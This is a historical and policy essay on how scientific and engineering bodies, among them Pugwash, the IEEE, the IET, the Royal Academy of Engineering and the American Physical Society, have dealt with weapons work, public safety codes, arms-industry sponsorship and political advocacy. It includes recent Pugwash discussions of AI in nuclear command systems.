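In 1962 American and Soviet scientists in Pugwash suggested getting around the problem by replacing the staffed stations with "black boxes", sealed instruments that would record tremors without anyone present. British Pugwash (2025) counts this proposal among the organisation's achievements. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described the plan in its March 1963 newsletter. The host country would have the boxes installed in its main earthquake zones, and an international body or the other side would control the equipment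 and collect the data.

The plan would spare the Soviet Union from hosting resident foreign staff and give the United States records from close to the source, where instruments pick up tremors too weak to be clear abroad. The seals were meant to make tampering obvious, but a record could still be ambiguous, and then someone would have to inspect the site. The US government therefore treated the boxes as a supplement to inspections, while the Soviet government hoped they would make most inspections unnecessary.

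The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the proposal, and in January 1963 his government again offered three inspections a year. The Americans lowered their demand from between ten and twelve to seven. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that a settlement had seemed possible before the talks reached deadlock. In August the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, so it required neither black boxes nor inspectors.

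The scientists' proposal therefore did not solve the problem it was meant to address. It did give the Soviet government a way to offer more monitoring without admitting many inspectors, at a time when the official talks had collapsed. This probably helped to keep a treaty under discussion, but it is hard to show that the treaty depended on it, because other pressures, including public anger about fallout, pushed governments towards the same agreement.

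### How much credit historians give

In 2006 the historian Kai-Henrik Barth gave one of the most favourable assessments of Pugwash. He called it the most important international effort by scientists in the Khrushchev and Brezhnev years, and credited it with ideas that shaped policy, especially on the 1963 treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. British Pugwash's *Pugwash history* claims more modestly that the organisation "contributed to the elaboration" of both treaties. Kraft and Sachse, who edited a volume of studies on Pugwash in different countries, call its influence on governments a "thorny question".

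Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) draw on a distinction between direct influence on state policy and indirect influence. The black boxes come closest to direct influence, because a head of government adopted them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited US and Soviet defences against each other's missiles, is a better example of indirect influence, because the scientists changed how some influential people thought.

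The argument for limiting missile defences is that building them can lead the other side to build more missiles. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and would be deterred from attacking by the prospect of 200 hitting its cities in reply. If one side builds a defence that might stop most of the missiles that survive a first strike, the other can no longer count on deterring it and will build more. Both sides end up poorer and no safer. American participants put this argument to Soviet colleagues, who at first did not accept it because it meant leaving their own people undefended. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista writes that the Americans "worked hard to persuade them".

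Evangelista had used Soviet archives for an earlier book on the subject. There he found a September 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, defending the group's work. The report shows that Soviet officials knew of the discussions. But Millionshchikov was trying to keep his government's support a few months after the treaty was signed, so he had a strong reason to exaggerate what Pugwash had achieved.

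The German researcher Bernd Kubbig called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers" in this case, which seems about right. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study published on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion. Its author thinks that if the informal talks had any effect, it was to make Soviet negotiators keen on extensive limits, but doubts that Pugwash was necessary for the final outcome.

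### Suspicion in the West and control in the East

Many Western officials thought Pugwash served the Soviet Union. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee on internal security published a staff study of the conferences, and critics called the participants communist "stooges". Pugwash's leaders tried to protect themselves by inviting Western scientists from across the political spectrum, including some close to government. They were also careful with the word "peace", because Soviet propaganda used it so much. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist who had helped to organise the first conference, stepped back because he feared his politics would damage Pugwash's reputation.

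The suspicion had some basis. Soviet members of the Continuing Committee belonged to their country's political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Communist Party control prevented Czechoslovak scientists from participating independently, and the Chinese government managed its delegation to suit its interests. Rotblat maintained that participants came "representing nobody but ourselves", but a Soviet scientist who openly contradicted his government could hardly expect to travel to the next conference.

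The same links made the Soviet participants worth talking to. An independent dissident might have been more candid but could not have carried an idea to Khrushchev. After the Moscow conference of 1960, Western governments increasingly saw that Pugwash could be useful and began to send advisers. They too tried to control the contacts. In the early 1960s, the US State Department barred members of a government arms control advisory board from pursuing separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

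According to Kraft and Sachse, the claim that scientists could set aside their national loyalties was a myth, but one that Pugwash needed. The participants knew each other's interests, but by treating one another as individuals they could explore a compromise without making an official offer. Their governments could disown it if it went badly.

### Advising governments or condemning them

The Vietnam War strained this arrangement, and American physicists were quarrelling over the war in their own society too. Some Pugwash participants wanted the organization to condemn the American war, while others feared that American scientists would then lose their access to Washington. In the summer of 1967 two French Pugwashites, Herbert Marcovich and Raymond Aubrac, instead carried a message to Hanoi on behalf of the US government, with Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, as the go-between.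 Aubrac knew Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president, personally. The contact lasted until October and did not lead to peace talks.

A condemnation would probably not have ended the war either. But Pugwash would have lost its access to the US government, which would not have used people from an organisation that had just denounced it. Protest groups do not have such access, but an organisation that wants to keep it may stay quiet about a wrong that many of its participants see clearly.

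Participants disagreed more deeply about nuclear weapons themselves. In the 1960s, American and Soviet delegates started from deterrence and discussed how to make it more stable. Japanese participants, with Hiroshima and Nagasaki in mind, wanted to abolish the weapons. The ABM argument was a success for the first group, but it preserved each side's ability to destroy the other. That was far from the manifesto's appeal to renounce war, though the advisers could reasonably reply that governments were not going to disarm and that making the arms race less dangerous was still an improvement.

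The leaders never fully settled how public to be. In December 1978 the Executive Committee, formerly the Continuing Committee, could not agree on how far Pugwash should "go public", according to its newsletter. The committee did sometimes make public appeals. In June 1992 nine of its members wrote to Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin asking for a permanent ban on nuclear tests, as Spector reported in *Top Scientists Send Nuclear Test Ban Plea To Bush, Yeltsin*.

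### What Rotblat asked of scientists

Rotblat, Pugwash's Secretary General from 1959 to 1973, demanded more of scientists than the organization did. He had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos but left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building one. He then moved into radiation biology.

In 1995 Joseph Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their work to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world affairs and eventually to get rid of them. Pugwash was so discreet that few people had heard of it. In his Nobel lecture, Rotblat argued that scientists are responsible for what others do with their discoveries. He endorsed the physicist Hans Bethe's appeal for all scientists to stop working on nuclear weapons. He also proposed a voluntary oath for scientists, modelled on the Hippocratic oath and intended especially for those starting their careers.

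A voluntary oath is only advisory, but it could reach scientists before they choose an employer, whereas few physicians had even heard of the AMA's rule on executions. The objection is that the scrupulous would leave weapons laboratories to people with fewer doubts. Pugwash itself depended on people who had not followed Rotblat's example. If every conscientious physicist had left weapons work in 1944, Pugwash would have had far fewer participants in the 1960s who understood warheads and could get a minister's attention.

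### Statements and meetings in 2025 and 2026

Pugwash has lately been much more willing to speak in public. Its list of statements contains ten from the year to March 2026, including two on Gaza, one on an attack on Venezuela and two on attacks on Iran. Karen Hallberg, the Secretary General, gives part of the reason in *Remember Your Humanity* (Hallberg, 2026), where she calls the present crisis more unstable than the gravest confrontations of the Cold War. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired early in 2026.

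Statements from Pugwash's leadership seem to be blunter than those from its Council. In March 2026 the leadership issued a statement whose title referred to "the U.S. and Israeli Military Attack on Iran". The Council was much more guarded in its statement after the Hiroshima conference of November 2025. It called any attack on nuclear facilities a grave breach of humanitarian law without naming an attacker, and deplored nuclear threats in the war in Ukraine without saying that Russia had invaded (Pugwash, 2025). Because its members come from opposing countries, the Council may be unable to agree on anything blunter. Critics could fairly accuse Pugwash of a double standard if its leadership named some aggressors and its Council avoided naming others.

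Pugwash still holds private meetings as well as issuing statements. Russian experts joined experts from the Nordic countries and elsewhere in Europe in a webinar in October 2026, according to Pugwash's *Nordic security*. Pugwash also publishes technical work, such as *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (Pugwash, 2026), a collection of papers from a Stockholm workshop.

The 2026 charter adds emerging technologies to the dangers that Pugwash exists to reduce, and artificial intelligence is now a regular subject. In its Hiroshima statement, the Council warned that AI and other technologies could shorten decision time in a crisis and so make accidental war more likely. It called for "coordinated restraint" in applying them to weapons, but held that governments need a common understanding of how AI is used in nuclear systems before they can set specific standards.

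Twenty specialists in fields including computer science, physics and law, along with people from industry, went further at a workshop in Rome on 13 July 2026. According to Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), they concluded that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough if software chooses what that person sees and leaves no time to question it. The person needs independent information and the authority to reject the machine's advice. The report recommends early agreement on a few basic rules even where compliance would be hard to verify, the first being that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It also suggests agreements not to attack nuclear command systems and restrictions on silent software updates.

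These proposals are much more definite than the Council's, but they are not Pugwash policy. The report carries a warning not to read it as a consensus statement or a formal position. The Council has to find wording that most of its members will accept, so it has less room to be specific than twenty people who commit nobody.

Over the next three days, Pugwash helped organise a larger assembly of Nobel laureates and experts on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome. Hallberg told the participants that AI without effective governance could "magnify global risks", according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). The assembly's Rome Declaration called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations, as Clarke (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear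 Arms Races*. According to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), AI is already changing how a nuclear crisis could develop, and attempts to govern the risks are struggling to keep up.

### Nobody is bound

Pugwash has never made a binding norm. A physicist could attend a conference on disarmament and then return to designing warheads without breaking any rule. Pugwash could decline to invite that physicist again, but it would then lose someone whose knowledge and contacts it needs. The physicist would not lose a job, a licence or the chance to publish by being excluded.

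Pugwash's founders mostly wanted to influence governments, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. A treaty binds far more people than a society's code, and Pugwash may have helped bring about more than one treaty. But it could do so only when governments were already willing to listen. When they are not, it can only make public statements, and the more it issues against a government, the less likely that government's advisers are to come to the next meeting.

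AI makes it harder to decide whom to invite. In the 1960s a few well-connected scientists could reach the governments that controlled nearly all nuclear weapons work. The Rome participants noted that private companies now do much of AI development and influence which restraints people consider realistic. An engineer who agreed in Rome that no machine should decide to launch a missile would still have to persuade an employer, and could not say that Pugwash forbids the work.

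## Engineering institutions and defence work

Unlike Pugwash, engineering institutions have members, codes of conduct and the power to expel. None of the large ones in the United States or Britain uses that power to stop members from working on weapons, and two British bodies expressly exempt defence work from some of their safety rules.

### Why weapons are harder than executions

The AMA could forbid physicians to take part in executions with little effect on its members' jobs, because very few of them ever attend one. Defence work, by contrast, is common among engineers. *Irresponsible Science?* (Parkinson and Wood, 2019) cites a trade association's figure of about 135,000 direct jobs in the British arms industry, and estimates that the armed forces have another 40,000 engineering and science jobs. The UK government's *Joint opinion piece on ESG* (2023) put direct jobs at 141,000. The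 industry totals include people who are not engineers, but an engineering institution that banned weapons work would still be requiring a great many members to change jobs.

Most people also think that some defence work is legitimate. International law recognises a country's right to defend itself, and this requires equipment that someone has to design. A physician who helps to kill a prisoner is using medicine against its purpose. It is hard to make the same complaint about engineers who do military work, because military engineering already existed when civil engineers took their name in the eighteenth century to distinguish themselves from it.

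Forbidden work is also hard to define in engineering. The AMA could list acts such as starting an intravenous line, but an engineer may spend a career on navigation software used in both ambulances and missiles, or on a bearing that the customer fits to both airliners and bombers.

Expulsion would also do little harm to most engineers, because they could continue defence work without being members. Many US states exempt engineers employed by manufacturers from the licensing laws, and in Britain anybody may work as an engineer without belonging to an institution.

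### How public safety became "paramount"

Early American engineering codes put the employer first. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told members that their first professional obligation was to protect the interests of their client or employer. It later merged into the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), now the world's largest engineering society. In its 1947 code, the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, a joint body of US societies, asked engineers to have "due regard" for public safety. In 1974, after a decade of public anger about unsafe cars, pollution and the Vietnam War, the council told engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount".

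A code that requires "due regard" for safety lets an engineer weigh it against cost or the employer's wishes, while one that makes safety "paramount" puts it first whenever they conflict. Other societies copied the sentence making safety paramount, and it is still the first canon in the *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of ASABE, the society for agricultural and biological engineers. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in all branches, uses almost the same words. The current IEEE code also uses "paramount", but the IEEE was slower to adopt it. Under an older IEEE code, which a university course was still using in 2015, engineers only had to make decisions "consistent with" public safety.

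### What the codes leave out

The IEEE code covers bribery, harassment, privacy and the social effects of "intelligent systems", but it does not mention weapons or military work. It does tell members to avoid injuring others, but only by "false or malicious actions", which hardly describes designing a missile for one's own government. (When the IEEE briefly barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers in 2019, it did so because of US export rules, not its code.)

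NSPE's code of ethics is more demanding about danger. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. But the code does not mention weapons either, and neither society defines "the public". An engineer at a missile factory could argue that the public means the country's own citizens, whom the missile protects. A critic would include the people it is used against. The codes clearly cover the risk of a missile exploding during production, but they give no guidance on building missiles that work as intended.

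Two British institutions exempt defence work from some of their conduct rules. Members of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) must take reasonable care to limit any danger of death or injury from their work (Rule 14) and must try to avoid damage to the environment and to man-made products (Rule 15). But under the IET's *Rules of Conduct*, lawful work on "equipment intended for the defence of a nation" breaches neither rule. The Institution of Engineering Designers' *Code & Rules of Professional Conduct* (2022) has a similar exemption, but it is attached to the clause about damaging things, so it is unclear whether it also covers the separate clause about danger to people.

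An IET member might design a guided bomb that a British company sells to Saudi Arabia under a government licence. The exemption refers to "a nation", so it isn't limited to Britain. It depends on the equipment's intended use, so a later strike on a hospital would not necessarily put the designer in breach. The work is also lawful as long as the licence stands. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that British licences for such sales had been unlawful, because ministers had not properly assessed whether earlier Saudi strikes broke humanitarian law. Even then, a complaint against a designer who had relied on a licence would probably have failed.

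Despite the exemption, the code still requires weapons engineers to be competent, report suspected bribery and warn employers of dangers. The IET can also enforce these duties better than the APA could enforce its own. The psychologist James Mitchell escaped an APA complaint by resigning, but an IET member who resigns after a complaint counts as a member until the case is over, and a panel can still expel them. The IET has therefore made its safety norm binding but chosen to exclude products that engineers design to kill people.

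### The critics inside the IEEE

In 1971 a group of engineers in New York formed the Committee for Social Responsibility in Engineering (CSRE), which objected to the military's hold on their profession. In *Engineers for Change*, the historian Matthew Wisnioski places the group within a wider dispute at the time over whether engineers could direct technology or merely served whoever paid for it. Stephen Unger, a Columbia professor who had worked to reform the IEEE, writes in *Review of Engineers for Change* (2013) that reformers made "a major effort" to persuade the IEEE to support engineers who got into trouble for acting ethically.

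They were asking the IEEE to do something new. It had limited itself to scientific and educational work, and many of its members made their living from military and space contracts. Other members also wanted change, because government cuts had put many engineers out of work and those who changed jobs often lost their pensions. The August 1972 newsletter of the IEEE's microwave engineering group (IEEE MTT-S, 1972) reported a joint statement on pensions by four engineering societies. It also described a proposal to change the IEEE's constitution so that the institute could serve the "pressing needs" of its 145,000 US members, with activities that would have been "unthinkable" a few years before.

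The IEEE amended its constitution that year and became a professional association as well as a learned society. A main reason for the change was members' livelihoods, many of which depended on defence, so the reform gave the IEEE more reason to protect military work. The critics got a Committee on Social Implications of Technology, which grew out of the CSRE and later became one of the IEEE's societies. It had about 2,000 members when *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*, an encyclopedia article, called it an important voice for ethical responsibility. The committee could publish and argue but had no power over what members did at work.

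### Three engineers at BART

The IEEE acted much more boldly in a case about train safety. In the early 1970s Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee worked on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new railway around San Francisco. They believed its automatic train control was unsafe. When managers did not act on their warnings, they took their concerns to a member of BART's board, and in March 1972 BART fired them. That October a train failed to stop at the end of the line in Fremont and ran off the track, injuring several people.

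The three engineers sued. In 1975, with encouragement from Unger's committee, the IEEE filed a friend-of-the-court brief, in which an outsider to a case advises the judge. The IEEE argued that an engineer's employment contract includes a duty to protect public safety, so an employer who fires an engineer for carrying out that duty breaks the contract. The engineers settled for a modest sum before any court ruled on the argument.

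The IEEE could file the brief without deciding whether railways were good. Its members could agree that a train should stop at the station, whatever they thought of the Vietnam War, and few of them worked for BART. The case of an engineer dismissed for refusing to design a bomb would have raised the same question about dismissal, but the IEEE would have been defending someone who thought thousands of fellow members were doing wrong.

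Even the support for safety did not last. Walter Elden, who in 1977 presented the board with a proposal for a committee on members' conduct, describes the IEEE's difficulties in a first-hand history, *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*. By 2000, according to another member's account, ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, staff were telling the ethics committee to keep out of disputes between employees and employers. In 2005 the board wrote this restriction into the committee's operating manual, so an engineer like the BART three could no longer turn to the committee for help against an employer.

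Unger thought a trade union would protect ethical engineers better than any society, but the only engineering union he knew of was at Boeing. Its members build military aircraft as well as airliners, so the union would presumably be more willing to defend a whistleblower than to campaign against weapons.

### Who pays for the dinner

British institutions depend on arms companies for some of their sponsorship as well as for members' jobs. *Irresponsible Science?* examined 20 engineering and science bodies for Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR), a campaign group with hundreds of members in science and engineering. These were the results for four of them:

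| Body | Arms companies among event sponsors | Arms companies among corporate members or partners |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Academy of Engineering | Nearly 60% at its most prestigious events | 15% |
| IET | 23% at its main events | 21% |
| EngineeringUK | 20% at the Big Bang Fair, including the armed forces | 18% |
| Institution of Civil Engineers | Some | 14% |

*Irresponsible Science?* (2019), a set of case studies by Scientists for Global Responsibility, lists BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, as lead sponsor of the Big Bang Fair, a large science fair for schoolchildren. The company was also involved in 16 of the Royal Academy of Engineering's 17 sets of materials for after-school clubs, according to the group's *Royal Academy of Engineering* (2019). One lesson, "Drone: friend or foe?", aimed to dispel the "myth" that drones are just weapons or toys, but did not discuss the military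 drones that its sponsor was developing. In physics, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, sponsored the Institute of Physics' awards dinner for several years.

The percentages are shares of companies, so they do not show how much the companies paid. SGR also used a broad definition of an arms company. Its list includes Rolls-Royce, which also makes engines for airliners, and Dassault Systèmes, which Parkinson and Wood call a leading French arms company. Dassault Systèmes sells design software, while its sister company, Dassault Aviation, makes warplanes. A stricter count would still include BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin and the missile maker MBDA, which were among the most prominent sponsors.

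Scientists for Global Responsibility (SGR) has weaker evidence on investments. The 15 bodies that held investments disclosed so little that SGR could trace only about 5 percent of their assets. Its *Update on financial links with fossil fuels and arms corporations* (2022) calculates that if the IET had £30 million in one BlackRock fund, about £64,000 would be in "controversial" weapons such as cluster munitions and £59,000 in nuclear weapons. Together, these sums are about 0.4 percent of the hypothetical £30 million, and SGR did not know how much the IET actually had in the fund. The moral objection to owning even a small stake in a cluster bomb maker may be sound, but no institution depends on the income from holdings this small.

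### Criticism and replies

SGR objects that the arms industry is the only one whose products people use to injure and kill on purpose. SGR is most critical of exports. In the decade to 2017, the British government licensed £12 billion of military exports, 31 percent of the total, to 29 of the 30 countries that the Foreign Office considered human rights priorities.

SGR also objected that engineering bodies tell members in their codes to reject bribery, yet several of their sponsors had paid large penalties for malpractice, including $450 million for BAE Systems and $820 million for Rolls-Royce. It proposed that institutions cut financial ties with any company, in any industry, that had received a significant penalty in the previous five years. An institution with a broad membership could adopt that rule without taking a position on war or defence, and would be holding sponsors to a standard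 it already sets for members.

In their replies, the institutions mostly cited the breadth of their remit. The Institute of Physics (2021) said its mission was to support physicists in every sector where they work, including defence, so it would not be "fulfilling our remit" if it excluded that sector. This is a good reason to admit physicists who build warheads and offer them training, but it does not justify letting warhead makers sponsor an awards dinner. SGR's campaigner, Kalaugher (2022), complained in *Are UK's professional science organisations putting their money where their mouths are?* that the reply avoided the question. Some of the institute's members were also unhappy, and in *IOP and investment in defence and fossil fuel*, Tsoumpas, Povey and colleagues (2022) criticised its investments in companies involved with nuclear weapons.

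The Royal Academy of Engineering told SGR that it was "difficult to represent all the views of the Fellows" in its investments, but its *Academy Ethical Positions* now excludes companies involved in "military weapons", tobacco or gambling from its share investments. The Academy also allows no corporate funders' logos on its school materials, which meets one of SGR's main demands.

Elsewhere the response was mixed. By 2022, three of the scientific bodies in the original study had stopped investing in arms companies, though Kalaugher admitted it was hard to tell how much the campaign had contributed to the change in investment policies. SGR had found no ethical investment policy at the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, whereas the British Medical Association, the British Psychological Society and five other health bodies all excluded arms companies from their investments (Scientists for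 Global Responsibility, 2022). Physicians may feel more strongly about weapons than engineers do, but they also give up very little by condemning them, because hardly any physicians have jobs making weapons.

The academy takes money from arms companies despite its investment policy. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *The Academy thanks our donors and partners* lists Boeing and Rolls-Royce as partners and MBDA as a sponsor, and gives total support from all donors in 2024/25 as £4.7 million. The academy follows government advice in refusing to work with anyone involved in the "proliferation of weapons of mass destruction", but the government does not regard Britain's own nuclear weapons as proliferation. Government grants made up about 60 percent of the academy's income in 2019, so even without corporate sponsors it would depend on the government, the arms industry's most important British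 customer.

The academy's choice to sell the shares and keep the sponsors is odd. When it sells a share in MBDA's owners, another investor buys the share and MBDA loses nothing. Sponsorship gives MBDA publicity among young engineers and gives the academy income that it would lose if it criticised MBDA.

### Defence work as a duty

Some supporters think defence work is more than permissible. If a democracy may defend itself against invasion, someone has to build its air defences, and an engineer who accepts the protection but refuses the work leaves it to others. Wars may also be worse if skilled engineers stay away, because inaccurate weapons kill more bystanders. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made these arguments more persuasive in Europe. In its 2023 piece, the UK government defended investment in arms companies partly by saying that there were "not too many ESG outfits in Russia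 or North Korea", referring to the environmental, social and governance criteria that many ethical funds use.

The argument is convincing for air defence in a country under threat. It shows that a society needs some engineers to do the work, but not that any particular engineer must, and a country can respect those who refuse as long as enough others are willing. It also does not justify everything arms companies sell. Selling a bomb to a government that attacks civilians does not protect the engineer's neighbours, unless the sale keeps open a factory that the country will need later. An institution that took the duty seriously would therefore consider who the customer was, but the IET's exemption applies whoever the customer is.

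British institutions have recently moved closer to the government's view. In June 2025 the government published a Strategic Defence Review, a plan for rebuilding the armed forces. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Strategic Defence Review response*, its president, John Lazar, wrote that many Fellows had contributed to the review's initiatives and warned that a shortage of engineers could undermine national security. He added that other sectors needed engineers too. BCS, the British computing society, has a specialist defence group that asks members, in its code of conduct, to act in line with the values of both the society and the Ministry of Defence. Professional bodies rarely bind members to the values of a government department, even in groups they join by choice.

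Pressure on funds has also grown. In a House of Commons debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Defence Industry* (2026), an MP complained that British defence companies were losing potential investment because funds put ESG criteria first. The MP was objecting to policies like the academy's own exclusion of military weapons.

Opponents' objections have become more specific. On 3 November 2025, *An Open Letter to the Royal Academy of Engineering* (2025) asked the academy to drop MBDA, BP and the mining company Rio Tinto as sponsors of National Engineering Day. MBDA makes the folding wings of the GBU-39, a guided bomb. The letter cited an investigation that had verified 24 Israeli air strikes in Gaza in which the bomb killed civilians, including children each time. It also relied on a UN commission's September 2025 finding that Israel was committing genocide.

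The letter had 126 signatories, including a gardener, an illustrator and a film maker as well as engineers. The academy has around 1,600 Fellows and could easily ignore it. But the academy's defenders will find the case of the wings hard to answer, because the letter concerns a particular component and particular strikes. Someone who accepts other defence work could still think that the wings' maker is a poor choice of sponsor for a day celebrating how engineers improve lives.

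### When an ethics rule breaks the law

If critics persuaded an American institution to forbid its members to work on some kind of weapon, it would have to consider antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain competition. Professional codes are agreements among people who compete for work, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the National Society of Professional Engineers could not exempt a rule from antitrust law by calling it ethics.

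Engineers had long disliked competing on price. In 1949 the American Society of Civil Engineers declared it "unprofessional and inconsistent with honorable and dignified bearing" to take part in competitive bidding (ASCE 2007). NSPE put a similar ban in section 11(c) of its 1964 code. In practice, according to LexPlug's summary of the case, a consulting engineer could not discuss a price until the client had chosen an engineer. A client who disliked the price could then turn to another engineer, but could not compare two offers side by side.

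The US government sued. NSPE's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the society was in the extraordinary position of opposing the government while "advocating the public interest" (US Supreme Court, oral argument). The society argued, plausibly, that engineers who compete on price would cut corners and make buildings and bridges less safe. The trial court had rejected this defence without deciding whether bidding made work more dangerous, and the Supreme Court upheld that approach in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

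The court based its reasoning on the "rule of reason", under which judges ask whether a restraint helps or harms competition. NSPE had asked it to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. The justices answered that Congress had settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and that a profession could not reopen it for its own market, even if its safety argument was true.

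The courts also barred NSPE from publishing official opinions that competitive bidding was unethical. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, NSPE argued that this violated its freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the rule. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented on this point because he thought the society should remain free to say what it considered ethical. A society that makes its guideline advisory may still face legal trouble, because even a guideline without a penalty can be illegal if it helps competitors act together.

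The ruling left most professional ethics alone:

| Rule or practice | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| No member may quote a price before the client has chosen an engineer | Unlawful |
| An individual engineer declines to bid on price | Lawful, because the ruling only stops the society from forbidding bids |
| No member may cut fees so far that the work becomes dangerous | Not affected, because it targets unsafe work |
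| Members must be honest, competent and open about dangers | Not affected |
| No member may work on a certain kind of weapon | Untested |

Quinn (1980) stressed the second point to fellow engineers in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*. The third comes from NSPE's own ethics board, whose *Protest Low Fee Proposal* treated fee-cutting as unethical if it led to "incompetent and dangerous service". Congress could impose a rule that the society could not. The Brooks Act of 1972 requires federal agencies to choose engineers on their qualifications and then agree a fair price, which is close to the practice NSPE wanted for every client.

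A ban on weapons work would be harder to defend than a safety rule, because competing firms would be agreeing not to serve a customer. In 1987 a federal judge found that the AMA had organised an illegal boycott through an ethics rule against working with chiropractors, although the AMA argued that it was protecting patients. An appeals court agreed with the judge in 1990. A society that defended a weapons ban by saying the country would be better off without the weapon would be making an argument similar to the one that failed in 1978.

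A reasonable reply is that NSPE's rule protected its members' fees and the AMA's rule weakened a rival profession, whereas engineers who gave up weapons contracts would lose money. A judge might well accept this distinction, but a society would have to pay for a lawsuit first. Defending members who individually refuse weapons work, as the IEEE defended the BART engineers, would be much less risky because every firm could still bid for the contract.

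## Physics and computing societies since the Vietnam War

While engineers were arguing over the purpose of the IEEE, some physicists and programmers wanted their societies to oppose the war in Vietnam. The constitution of the American Physical Society (APS) then gave it a single purpose, to advance and spread the knowledge of physics, and for most of its history its officers had taken this to mean journals and meetings. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society of computing researchers and practitioners, was founded in 1947. Its founders had worried more about companies than about politics. Edmund Berkeley, who helped write the first bylaws, told the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, that the second bylaw was a declaration that ACM would never become an IBM organisation.

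### The Schwartz amendment

In 1967 Charles Schwartz, a nuclear theorist at Berkeley, sent the magazine Physics Today a letter urging physicists to oppose the war. The editors rejected it because it dealt neither with "physics as physics" nor with "physicists as physicists", as Casper recounts in *Physicists and public policy* (1974). Schwartz then tried to change the society's constitution. An amendment needed signatures from 1 percent of the 24,000 members, and he collected 248, just enough.

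A proposed amendment, published in Physics Today's *APS to Consider Whether It Should Discuss Public Issues* (1967), would have let members of the American Physical Society (APS) vote on resolutions about "any matter of concern to the society". One percent of the members could have put a resolution on the ballot, and a simple majority of those voting would have passed it. The society would have had to send out a summary of the arguments on both sides. The amendment itself needed two-thirds of the votes cast to pass.

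The amendment did not mention Vietnam, but Schwartz explained in *Should APS Discuss Public Issues?* (Physics Today, 1968) that a society should also face an outside crisis if it threatened a general catastrophe, and that the war was such a crisis. He thought that support from 1 percent of members was enough to make a question "of concern to the society". The magazine's editors had assumed that the council, the society's governing body, would decide what the phrase meant. On their reading, the council could have kept the war off the ballot, and the amendment would have achieved very little.

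Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, thought it would be "a corruption of democracy" if every society discussed politics regardless of its purpose. He was one of two opponents quoted in Physics Today's *Controversy Warms as APS Sets Public-Issue Session* (1967). Other opponents feared for the federal money that university physics depended on and for the standing of physicists who advised the government. Supporters of political discussion replied that those advisers were a small group who chose one another and passed themselves off as the voice of science. They also pointed out that physicists had never debated how much of their research money should come from the military.

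The hardest objection for Schwartz to answer concerned expertise, and he partly conceded it. He wanted the society to face the war "not because we have any unique competence in this matter", but because physicists shared responsibility for it with everyone else. Physicists do share that responsibility as citizens, but this doesn't explain why they should speak through a physics society. After the vote, the editor of Physics Today warned in *What We Are Not Against* (1968) against the "halo effect". He argued that a physicist who has solved a problem about parity conservation should not use that success to persuade people on matters unrelated to physics.

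The society sent out ballots in May 1968, and the council enclosed a statement against the amendment when it was too late for anyone to answer. Members complained in Schmidt, Montgomery and colleagues' *Electioneering at the polls* (1968), and nine physicists at Pittsburgh, some of them opponents of the amendment, asked for a new vote. The council replied that it had no guidelines to follow because members had never before proposed an amendment by petition.

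The amendment needed two-thirds of the vote and got about a quarter. The council's conduct was unfair, but the amendment would almost certainly have failed anyway.

The 1968 ballot asked only whether members should be able to start a vote on taking public positions on social issues. The result therefore doesn't establish Casper's conclusion that a large majority did not want the society to take such positions, though many members no doubt felt that way. The council could already speak when it wished. In 1948 it had attacked the House Un-American Activities Committee for its treatment of Edward Condon, a former president of the society, according to *The American Physical Society's Defense of Human Rights* (Gerjuoy, 2015). After 1968 the council spoke more often. It resolved to boycott states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, and it endorsed nuclear arms control, which led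 President Reagan's science adviser to attack it, according to *Consciousness Raising* (APS News, 2000). The members who voted no in 1968 had left the council to choose which political issues the society addressed.

### Discussion without a position

The physicists who had lost the vote founded their own group, Scientists for Social and Political Action. Some 300 people crowded into its first meeting in January 1969, during the society's conference in New York. According to *History of SESPA* (Fox, 1970), the group had no officers and no membership conditions. Martin Perl, a future Nobel laureate, opened the meeting by saying that the group would not be radical, but Schwartz, who spoke next, said he thought it would be. The group soon added engineers to its name and later became Science for the People.

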